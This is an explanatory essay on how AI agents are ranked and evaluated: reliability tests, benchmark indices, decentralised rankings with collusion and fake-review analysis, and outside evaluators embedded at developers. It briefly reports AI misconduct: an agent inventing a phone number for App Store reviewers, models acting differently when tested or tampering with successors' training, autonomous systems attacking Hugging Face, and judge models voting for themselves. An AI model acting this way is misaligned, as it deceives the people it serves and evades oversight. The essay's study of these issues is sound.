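The group tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 tasks from the airline test, leaving out 24 airline tasks in which other researchers had found errors. Each model attempted every task five times. The group then reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail at random, and changed the names and formats of the data the tools returned. It also asked each agent how confident it was in its work.

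Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Most models coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. Newer models' stated confidence matched their overall success rate more closely, but on GAIA it was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A user can therefore estimate how many answers are wrong but still has to check them all.

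These results come from two benchmarks with one scaffold each, so another scaffold might produce different results. The overall reliability score also depends partly on the choice to weight consistency, robustness and predictability equally. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare but disastrous failure. Their paper also benefited from the openness they recommend, because four readers found a mistake in the consistency calculation in an early version and the group corrected it.

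### Joining many benchmarks in one index

HAL gives each benchmark its own table. Many readers want a single number, but a plain average of a model's scores rewards models that happened to take easy tests. The research group Epoch AI, which has taken some money from developers, deals with this problem in its Epoch Capabilities Index. It fits an item response model to scores from many benchmarks, with this formula for the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b*:

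score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_b × (C_m − D_b)))

*C* is the model's ability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope *a* determines how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The curve has the same shape as the one in the Bradley–Terry model, with a test in place of the opponent. Software searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the known scores.

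Suppose model A has taken an easy test and a hard one, while model B has taken only the easy one. For simplicity, let both tests have a slope of 1 and set the easy test's difficulty to 0. The zero point is arbitrary because scores depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Average of known scores | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 50% | 69% | 2 |
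| B | 73% | not taken | 73% | 1 |

With a slope of 1, the formula rearranges to C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)). For A on the easy test this is ln(0.88 / 0.12), or about 2, so A's ability is 2. A scored 50% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is also 2. B's 73% on the easy test gives it an ability of about 1. B has the higher plain average, but A ranks first under the item response model, which predicts that B would score only 27% on the hard test.

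The same method can compare two models that have no test in common, as long as other models have taken some of the tests each one took. This lets Epoch place old and new models on one scale, although the old ones were never run on today's hardest tests. The scale still needs new tests, because strong models get nearly the same score on easy ones. On the easy test above, raising a model's ability from 4 to 5 would raise its expected score only from 98% to 99%.

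Flaws in the benchmark scores carry over into the index. If a model has seen the answers to a benchmark, or ran with an unusually good scaffold, some of that advantage will be counted as ability. Like a Bradley–Terry rating, the index also hides differences in performance between kinds of work. Because Epoch publishes the scores and the method, a sceptic can leave out a doubtful benchmark and recalculate the index.

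### The setup is part of what is ranked

Testing every model with the same setup can favor some models over others. HAL's tables contain an example. On CORE-Bench Hard, no model scored above 51.1% with CORE-Agent, the scaffold written for that benchmark, which suggested that agents could do only about half of the work. Kapoor and colleagues then ran Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, a programming scaffold from Anthropic, and it scored 77.8%. After they corrected grading errors by hand, the score was 95.5%, and they declared the benchmark solved.

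ARC Prize, a non-profit that publishes the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, verifies results and reports the setup that produced them. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra therefore leads Claude by 21 points on their best scores but trails it by almost 9 when both use the standard setup.

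Only one of the two models had an adapted setup, so the 21-point lead is not a fair comparison. The standard scores do not show which model is better either. A company that plans to build software around one model may learn more from the adapted score, while a company that wants to switch freely between models may prefer the standard one. A ranker that verifies both scores must still choose which one should determine the rank.

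A ranker with a standard harness makes that decision for all its readers, and its influence grows as more people adopt the harness. HAL's own group warned in an October 2026 survey of agent evaluation, which Liu cites, that a widely used framework concentrates the influence of its default metrics.

### When the work lapses

The most serious weakness of this approach is that grants are small compared with the cost of testing agents. In June 2026, Arena was earning the equivalent of HAL's $40,000 about every three and a half hours. HAL had to leave gaps even in its first round. Its team estimated that testing Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web would cost about $20,000, half as much as everything else combined, so it tested a cheaper model instead.

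Better tests are more expensive to run. If the reliability group ran each variation once, it needed at least 12 runs of every task. With 15 models and 191 tasks, that is about 34,000 runs on two benchmarks, more than HAL had needed for nine. Besides paying for compute, rankers need someone to repair the software whenever a developer changes how its models work. HAL's team found that some companies replaced a model with another version under the same name without notice.

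Two prominent university rankings stopped taking new models in 2026 or earlier. One of them, Stanford's HELM, is an older open project that ranks language models. It has added no evaluations to its leaderboards since 1 June 2026. According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers now maintain it when they have time, and some tests may stop working as developers change or withdraw models.

HAL's team had planned to maintain and extend the leaderboard for two years. Instead, it stopped adding models to concentrate on research into reliability, and HAL's code repository was archived in July 2026, about nine months after the paper first appeared. Money may have had little to do with the decision. Universities reward new research more than maintenance, so a ranking that depends on researchers can lapse even when its funders are satisfied.

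The team's next project, CRUX, moved further away from rankings. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks can overstate agents' abilities, because a task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough for developers to train on. Benchmarks can also understate an agent's abilities when it fails for a trivial reason, such as a CAPTCHA. In CRUX, the team therefore gives an agent one long task in the real world, lets people help with incidental obstacles, and studies the log closely.

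In the first CRUX test, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded, but needed one avoidable human intervention after it forgot where it had stored some login details. It also made up a telephone number for Apple's reviewers. The test cost about $1,000. Developing the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it. An accuracy table would have left out most of this. But Kapoor and colleagues accept that such evaluations "cannot cleanly rank models", because a few runs are not enough to tell whether one agent is better than another or just luckier.

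Supporters of open rankings can reply that a lapsed project is still useful. Hardy and colleagues published their analysis of HAL's runs three months after the repository was archived, and HAL's team still responded when Liu reported errors. Open code also lets another group resume the work, and HELM's licence allows anyone to do so.

This reply is stronger for researchers than for buyers, because old logs are still good evidence about how to test agents but weak evidence about which agent to buy now. When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1%, and by November one had reached 100%. The best entries in HAL's tables are all models from 2025.

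## The case for decentralised rankings with no single owner

Arena's managers can change what its ranking measures, and HAL stopped taking new models when its team turned to other research. Supporters of decentralised rankings blame both problems on having one organisation in charge. If nobody owns a ranking, they argue, a developer has nobody to pay for a better place in it, and the ranking can outlive any one team. The aim of Recall, a network that ranks AI agents through public competitions, is for the best agents to rise through "verified performance, not marketing budgets".

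In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that the curator of a private benchmark alone controls access, updates and scoring, so outsiders cannot tell whether a higher score reflects ability or a favourable choice of questions. Recall argues that no single organisation can define good performance for every skill people need, so users should help write the tests.

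### Tests that a community writes and later publishes

Wohnig and colleagues propose PeerBench, which treats a benchmark like a supervised exam. Questions stay secret while they count towards the ranking and become public afterwards. Each test goes through six steps:

1. A contributor writes a test and a program that scores the answers. The contributor also deposits a stake, a sum that the platform can confiscate for misconduct.
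2. The platform records a hash of the test, a short code computed from its contents. Changing the test would change the code, so the contributor cannot secretly swap questions after seeing the answers.
3. The contributor runs the test once on every registered model and records the answers and scores.
4. The platform assigns at least three reviewers at random. They see small portions of the test and rate its quality from −1 to 2. Reviewers with better reputations have more influence on the result.
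5. The platform gives the test a weight, which determines how much it counts in the ranking.
6. When newer tests replace it, the platform publishes the questions, answers, scores and reviews.

The weight depends on the test's quality and the contributor's reputation:

weight = max(0, 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × min(2, reputation / 100))

Suppose one test has a quality of 1.5 and a contributor with a reputation of 100, while another has a quality of 0.5 and a contributor with no reputation. The tests' weights are 1.35 and 0.35. A model that scores 40% on the first test and 90% on the second gets a weighted average of 50%, compared with a plain average of 65%.

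A contributor's reputation is the sum of all their quality ratings, plus bonuses for verified credentials, so it grows with the number of tests they submit. A contributor with a reputation of 200 would get a weight of 0.6 for a test that reviewers rate at 0, slightly more than the 0.56 a newcomer with no reputation would get for a test rated at 0.8. Reviewers gain reputation when their ratings match the consensus, which discourages careless reviewing but penalises a reviewer who finds a flaw that the others missed. Wohnig and colleagues describe the weight formula as open to change.

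PeerBench also relies on one central server, which admits participants, assigns reviewers, updates reputations and publishes the rankings, so whoever runs it could still favour a developer. The hashes and published records would expose some kinds of interference, though not a biased choice of reviewers. Wohnig and colleagues suggest that a neutral organisation such as NIST could host the service, which would make it a community project with a trusted operator.

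### Models that judge one another

Yin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized Arena*, replace Arena's human voters with the models in the table. The method starts with six models, each of which judges pairs of answers from the others. A new model then joins in three stages:

1. It answers the same questions as the model in the middle of the table, and the other models vote on which answers are better. If it wins, it next faces the model in the middle of the upper half, and so on. In a table of 64 models, about six such comparisons are enough to find its approximate place.
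2. It faces its nearest neighbours, for example the two models above and the two below, until its place stops changing.
3. Software turns the votes into ratings, much as Arena does, but gives more weight to judges that have high ratings themselves.

On one set of questions, this procedure gave almost the same result as comparing every pair, using about 520,000 judgements instead of 2.2 million.

Yin and colleagues ranked 66 chat models, not agents, by having models judge one another, and compared the order with Arena's, which is based on human votes. The rank correlation was 0.974, where 1 means an identical order. That is close agreement for a method without human voters, but with 66 models, it still allows a typical difference of about four places between the two rankings. MixEval, a benchmark whose questions have fixed answers and need no judges, reached 0.965, so most of the agreement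 with human voters did not require models to judge one another.

Pooling judges reduces the damage from a biased one. When Meta's Llama 3 70B judged alone, the correlation on one set of questions was 0.815, compared with 0.956 for the pool. Llama and Google's Gemma 2 27B tended to vote for themselves and for models from the same family, which pushed those models sharply up the rankings.

The pool helps only if its members have different biases. A developer who entered many related models would gain many judges that favour its models. Yin and colleagues found that agreement with Arena improved as they raised the number of judges from 8 to 26, but they drew the smaller groups at random, so the experiment does not test a deliberately packed pool. Someone must also decide which models may join, which gives them some of the power that decentralisation was meant to remove.

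### Tokens and public registries

Other designs keep their records on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Bittensor divides its network into "subnets", each a market for one AI service, such as translation. Participants called miners provide the service, and validators score their work. The network pays both in its own token.

A validator's influence depends on its stake, meaning the tokens it has deposited plus any that other holders have assigned to it. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* explains how the network combines validators' scores. Each validator divides a fixed total among the miners. For each miner, the network finds the highest score supported by validators with at least half of the stake, the stake-weighted median. It lowers any higher scores to that level, multiplies each validator's score by its stake and adds up the results. The network pays miners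 in proportion to their totals, and validators who scored a miner above the consensus lose some of their pay.

Recall runs live competitions and gives each agent a separate score for every skill, with a certainty level for each score. Certainty rises when the agent competes again or when people stake tokens on it. According to Recall, this backing can "supplement (but never override)" performance. People who back higher-ranked agents earn more.

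*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), first published as a draft in August 2025, proposes a standard for public records about agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains. Its authors come from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase (Singh, 2026). The standard defines three registries, which record agents' identities, clients' ratings, and independent checks of agents' work. It supplies public data but does not rank agents itself. Anyone can compute a ranking from the data, so a reader who distrusts one ranker can use another.

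### Five validators, two of whom collude

A network's ability to withstand dishonest scorers depends partly on how it combines their scores. Suppose five validators score three agents out of 100. Three validators are honest, but the other two have a financial interest in agent A, so they give it 100 and its rivals zero.

| Agent | Honest scores | Colluders' scores | Honest median | Mean of all five | Median of all five |
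|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60, 62, 64 | 100, 100 | 62 | 77.2 | 64 |
| B | 70, 72, 74 | 0, 0 | 72 | 43.2 | 70 |
| C | 61, 63, 65 | 0, 0 | 63 | 37.8 | 61 |

The honest order is B, C, A. Under the mean, the colluders move A from last place to first by a wide margin. The median keeps B in first place because the middle of five scores always lies within the range of the three honest ones. But the colluders can still choose where in that range it falls, which is enough to move A above C. A median therefore preserves large differences between agents better than small ones, and the best agents in a ranking often differ only slightly. If a third validator joined the colluders, A's median would rise to 100.

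Bittensor's rule is less reassuring than a plain median. If validators have equal stakes and each has a fixed total to divide, honest scoring would give A about 31% of the miners' pay. Collusion would raise that to 59% if the network did not cut excessive scores, and to 43% if it did. A would come first either way, because the rule cuts scores that are too high but does not raise the zeros that the colluders gave to B and C.

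The penalty on validators can make collusion unprofitable inside the network. With the penalty at its strongest and in full effect, the two colluders and A would together earn about 30% of all rewards, compared with 36% if they scored honestly. Collusion could still pay if first place brought A customers elsewhere.

All of this assumes that the colluders hold a minority of the stake. If the two of them held 60%, the weighted median for A would be 100, even though they were outnumbered.

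### What a proof can certify

Anyone who combines scores from strangers also needs evidence that the tests took place as described. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* specification lists three main ways to check an agent's work:

- **Repetition:** Validators run the job again and risk losing a stake if they report the result dishonestly.
- **Zero-knowledge proof:** A mathematical proof shows that a computation was carried out correctly without revealing the private data behind it.
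- **Trusted hardware:** A sealed part of a processor runs the program and signs a statement of which code it ran.

With a suitable setup, such methods can certify that the stated model took the stated test, produced the recorded answers and got the score the grading code assigned. A certificate tied to the exact model version would reveal unannounced changes like those HAL's team found. It would also let a developer prove a result without publishing the model.

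A proof cannot show that a test is good, that its questions represent useful work, or that nobody leaked them beforehand. HAL's harness recorded some airline attempts as failures without grading them, and even a perfect proof would have certified those wrong scores. By its own account, Ethereum's specification also "cannot cryptographically guarantee that advertised capabilities are functional and non-malicious".

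Repetition has another weakness for agents. An honest second run may not match the first, so a mismatch does not prove fraud. Ethereum's *ERC-8126*, a related proposal, would use zero-knowledge proofs to verify agents without exposing sensitive data, and would give each agent a risk score from 0 to 100. Readers would still have to decide whether the checks behind the score measure the right risks.

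### Fake reviewers

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on open ratings. They collected every ERC-8004 registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They traced the account that first sent money to each reviewer and flagged reviewers who shared a funding source, then removed the flagged ratings to see what was left.

| Blockchain | Registered agents | Agents with a valid file and a listed service | Reviewers flagged | Rated agents with no ratings left |
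|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 3% | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 4% | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 50,985 | 15% | 90.6% | 86.8% |

The largest groups of accounts with a shared source of money also rated one agent after another using the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. The shared money alone does not prove that one person controls the accounts. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came without evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task.

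Xiong and colleagues also found that manipulation was cheap. On each blockchain, the median agent needed only one additional top rating to reach an average of 90 out of 100, and submitting it typically cost less than six cents. The designers of ERC-8004 had warned that unfiltered averages were vulnerable to fake accounts, and they expected other services to filter reviewers.

Among agents that still had ratings after the flagged reviews were removed, those reviews had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues did not establish whether anyone lost money by relying on a manipulated score.

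They propose several defences, including:

- a median or trimmed mean in place of the plain mean;
- a fixed scale for each kind of rating;
- a limit on each reviewer's influence, since one reviewer had rated the same agent up to 1,181 times;
- evidence of a real payment or task behind each rating;
- a cost for reviewers that rises with their influence;
- a shared limit for accounts with the same source of money.

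Platforms that rely on votes can also make it harder to favour a particular agent. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes a company-run arena that hides agents' identities until after the vote and does not let the person who submits a task influence which agents compete. The arena sends a random sample of contests to three judges so the operator can measure how often they agree. The paper illustrates its method with invented and simulated numbers, so it does not show how well these safeguards work against a real attack.

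Wohnig and colleagues propose verifying contributors through evidence such as university email addresses and public profiles. A network that admits everyone is easy to flood with fake accounts. These checks make such accounts harder to create, but they also give some of the network's power to whoever decides which credentials count.

### Large holders and interested voters

Weighting votes by tokens held, instead of giving each account one vote, solves part of this problem, because splitting one stake among a hundred accounts does not increase its total influence. But this weighting gives the largest holders the most power. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) analysed 6.7 million daily records from Bittensor's 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of accounts held about 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of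 accounts could together control a majority.

Money also predicted rewards better than performance did. Among miners, the correlation with reward was roughly 0.5 to 0.8 for stake in most subnets, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for performance. The measure of performance was a trust score derived from the validators' own judgements, so part of the weak correlation may reflect a poor measure of quality.

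Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, which also builds decentralised AI, and their data end just before Bittensor changed how it values subnets. The concentration may have fallen since then, but large holders remain. In September 2026 the investment company Yuma had more than $200 million staked on Bittensor and also backed subnets there, according to Disrupts' *Yuma hits $200m staked on Bittensor as AI-crypto rails draw enterprise* (2026).

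Recall goes further and builds a financial interest in the ranked agents into its design. It argues that people who risk money on an agent provide useful information about its prospects, which is plausible because backers who choose badly can lose money. But token holders can also propose competitions and define how to score them, so a group could back an agent and then propose a contest that suits it. Recall's rule that stake cannot override performance does not prevent this, because the agent would win the contest on performance. A conventional ranker that owned shares in the agents it ranked would have an obvious conflict of interest. Recall spreads that conflict among many people, which makes it harder to exploit and harder to detect.

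### Secret questions and public checks

Decentralised rankers want anyone to be able to check a score, but a test loses its value once developers can study the questions. PeerBench therefore delays publishing its tests. A hash then lets readers confirm that the published test is the one that models took, but they can't examine the full test until it no longer counts towards the rankings.

The questions are also not fully secret before publication. The contributor knows them and could pass them to a developer. The developer may also receive them when the contributor tests a model on the developer's servers, and could then train its next model on them. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge this second risk and note that a new model's first score may be inflated until the older tests are retired.

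PeerBench's designers think the fairest arrangement would be to write the questions before the models appear, test all the models at the same time, and never use those questions again. This would require a constant supply of good new questions, and it would make models from different rounds harder to compare. Developers would also have to wait for the next round to have their models tested. PeerBench's prototype therefore prioritises immediate testing and accepts some risk that questions will leak.

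### How much people use these systems

Much of the activity on decentralised registries is not evidence about which agents work well. ERC-8004 had 173,473 registrations and more than 150,000 ratings within four months. But Xiong and colleagues could attribute only $0.70 in payments to the median agent on Base, and they found no working deployment of the registry for independent checks. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites another study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, that also found many registrations and little real operation.

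In the first week of Recall's arena for decentralised finance, more than 100 agents made over 100,000 trades worth $1.2 million, according to USV, a venture capital firm that has invested in Recall. Trading agents can be ranked by profit, which requires no grader. But one week's profits depend heavily on luck and market conditions, so they are weak evidence of an agent's skill, even at trading.

Of the systems described here, only Decentralized Arena has a published comparison with an outside ranking, and that comparison covers chat models. It used Arena's ranking, which is based on human votes, so it would not reveal any bias the two rankings share. It also does not test whether such votes predict useful work. PeerBench has a working prototype but no comparable published test of its rankings.

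*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a conventional research project, collected only 2,201 votes on 12 agents that operate computers. But each vote compared two anonymous agents under matched conditions, and the resulting ranking differed strikingly from those of fixed benchmarks. A buyer can learn more from those votes than from 150,000 ratings from people who may never have used the agents.

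## The case for outside evaluators admitted by the developers

HAL, Arena and the decentralised networks can test a model only if its developer releases or submits it. But developers use their strongest models internally first, often long before release, and never release some of them. Supporters of admitted evaluators conclude that measuring these models requires the developer's consent, and that clear rules can protect the judgement of evaluators working inside the company.

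Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that testing the finished model just before release comes too late. A model could do serious damage while only the company's staff are using it, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk depends on company procedures that no test of the model can reveal, and a model may behave differently if it notices it is being tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose early in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

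Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish all the evidence about safety, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Outsiders, it says, can examine the confidential material and publish reasoned conclusions.

Some people who rank AI systems for a living agree. Micah Hill-Smith, chief executive of Artificial Analysis, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist in the Princeton group behind HAL, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter. Like the other signatories, they did so in a personal capacity.

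### AEF-1 and its gaps

AEF-1, the Forum's standard, is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that evaluators fill in. METR used it for a report on four developers in May 2026, and Transluce plans to use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. The checklist makes evaluators' circumstances easier to compare, but its value depends on its questions. Bak-Coleman has gone through several of them looking for conflicts of interest that an evaluator could leave out.

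Bak-Coleman uses Goodfire to illustrate AEF-1's weaker treatment of competitors. Goodfire studies the inner workings of AI models and became one of OpenAI's assessors in November 2026. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, but the stake would not disqualify Goodfire from assessing OpenAI.

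American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations. Nothing in the public announcements shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, so this is a gap in the standard rather than evidence of a biased assessment.

The checklist asks whether anyone works for the developer or a direct competitor while working on the evaluation. Someone who left the developer a month ago, or is negotiating a job there, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

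Bak-Coleman found evaluators who had worked, or might work, for companies they assessed. One METR researcher had recently left OpenAI when they contributed to the May report, which assessed OpenAI among others. Another evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while taking part in METR's October assessment of that company. Bak-Coleman's source for the second case is METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the employment question required. But disclosure did not remove the conflict, because an evaluator who hopes to be hired by a company still has a reason to assess it favorably.

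AEF-1 has a general requirement that evaluators disclose potential conflicts of interest, and it specifically covers shares held by a spouse or partner. Bak-Coleman imagines a company founder who gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. The father has also invested in the company, and the sister offers her brother a well-paid job there during the evaluation. None of the checklist's specific questions would reveal any of this. The general requirement might, if the evaluator recognised these ties as conflicts and chose to report them.

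**Payment, access and publication.** The Forum's letter of September 2026 is more demanding here, and it places most of the duties on the companies. Besides the ban on payment that depends on the findings, it includes these conditions:

- Developers should admit several evaluators and let them report where they disagree with one another or with company staff.
- Evaluators should have the same systems, data, tools and offices as senior employees who do similar work, and should be able to talk to staff one to one.
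- Evaluators should be able to go directly to the company's board, and confidentiality agreements should be narrow.
- Developers should not retaliate against an evaluator for unflattering findings. Evaluators also need funding that will continue after such findings.

The condition on retaliation comes closest to answering Bak-Coleman's complaint that AEF-1 cannot deal with evaluators' hope of future access. It would protect an evaluator from a retaliatory lawsuit or a sudden loss of funding. It would do less to stop a company from choosing a different evaluator next time, because the company could nearly always give another reason.

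### The terms that developers have accepted

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. Anthropic admitted six METR employees in October. OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

The evaluators have published some of the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plans for Goodfire and METR.

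| Evaluator and developer | Work | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments by a team of six | Similar to an employee's, with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | METR publishes its results; Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers; six people for four months | Selected models, training data and records; approved employees | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions |
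| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour; six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | One report, covering released models only; OpenAI may request redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment is planned | Versions of the model and records from that run | METR publishes; OpenAI can redact confidential information |
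| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | The inner workings of models | Findings as the work goes on |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can redact them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it. Anthropic left METR's broadest conclusions about risk intact but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

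In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's view that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The terms therefore left METR room to criticise Anthropic, although readers could not check much of the reasoning behind METR's broader assessment.

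Redaction is a serious limitation in a young field. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. Readers can rely on an accountant's signature without seeing the invoices because accountants share detailed standards for reading them. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, so other experts would want to see it.

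OpenAI's agreement with Apollo bars OpenAI from requesting a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only after confirming it independently or getting a formal statement from OpenAI. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal.

Transluce faces a stricter limit: it will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.

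OpenAI wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it would be harder to justify for a performance score, which can be out of date within months.

OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can appeal to executives and then to the board committee, and it will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI declined. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

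In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee contacts Apollo without prior approval, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a complaint might reasonably keep quiet. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

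Developers can also end an arrangement or decline to renew it. For its May report, METR let Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI leave silently at any point before they approved the use of their confidential information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that this pilot was not meant to provide strong accountability. The pilot still improved on some earlier agreements, which required METR to submit certain reports for a company's approval.

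### Who pays the evaluators

Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that METR has not accepted payment from leading AI companies for running evaluations, in order to stay independent. Without that income, she wrote, METR still has to compete with those companies on pay, because judging their increasingly complex arguments about how they train their models and make them safe requires staff who could otherwise work for them.

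Donors have so far met that cost. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative based at TED), several foundations, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. METR cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of leading AI companies.

Like METR, the non-profit auditor AVERI accepts free model use from developers. Mint Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI refuses cash from leading developers and their executives but takes credits from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Transluce takes no fee for its pilot, and OpenAI provides the computing power, equipment and workspace.

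The case for accepting credits is that they can be spent only on testing, so they don't enrich anyone at the evaluator. They also cost the developer less than their list price. But if a developer withdrew them, an evaluator that had planned its research around free credits would have to find the money elsewhere or run fewer tests. Credits therefore make an evaluator less financially dependent on the developer than a fee would, but they still give the developer some leverage.

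A pooled fund could reduce that leverage. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading developers pay into a common fund, which an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would help start. No single company could then punish an evaluator by withholding its fee. The companies would still share an interest in lenient evaluators, so it would matter a great deal who chose the recipients. A pool also helps a ranker because every developer in the table has paid into it, whatever its rank.

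### Friends, donors and former colleagues

The objections to this model go beyond fees. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces the connections between AI companies, charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Wealthy investors in AI companies also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has spent heavily on AI safety. Bak-Coleman cites the head of Guidelight, a Forum member, who previously worked at OpenAI and at a philanthropy associated with the movement.

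The argument holds even if everyone acts in good faith. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in BP and Shell funded charities that funded the inspectors of oil companies. Most would want to know what the donors owned, even if every inspector was honest. However, according to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1 does not require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies.

These ties could bias an evaluation in either direction. A donor with shares in a developer might prefer reassuring reports. But many people in effective altruism believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and an evaluator who shares that belief might be too quick to see danger. For a ranking, uneven ties would be the greatest concern. If an evaluator's staff had many friends at one company and few at its rival, even slight leniency toward the first could change the order.

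Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues against METR in particular. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and points out that its authority depends on Anthropic's consent.

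This last objection is the strongest, because Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. A bank cannot dismiss those supervisors, but Anthropic could end METR's access. METR's main remedy would be to tell the public, which might embarrass a company that had advertised the arrangement but would not restore access.

The evaluators have answered some of this. After Bak-Coleman's first article, people involved in the Forum pointed to AEF-1, which fairly answered the suggestion that they had only asserted their independence. It did not settle the question of donors, and Bak-Coleman's second article attacked the standard itself.

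METR had already conceded part of Gyges's argument in its May report. It wrote that its need for good relationships with companies had affected the project's design and some smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. It had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. METR still stood by its conclusions. Its conflict-of-interest policy sets a good test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would trust the assessment materially less, but METR applies that test to itself.

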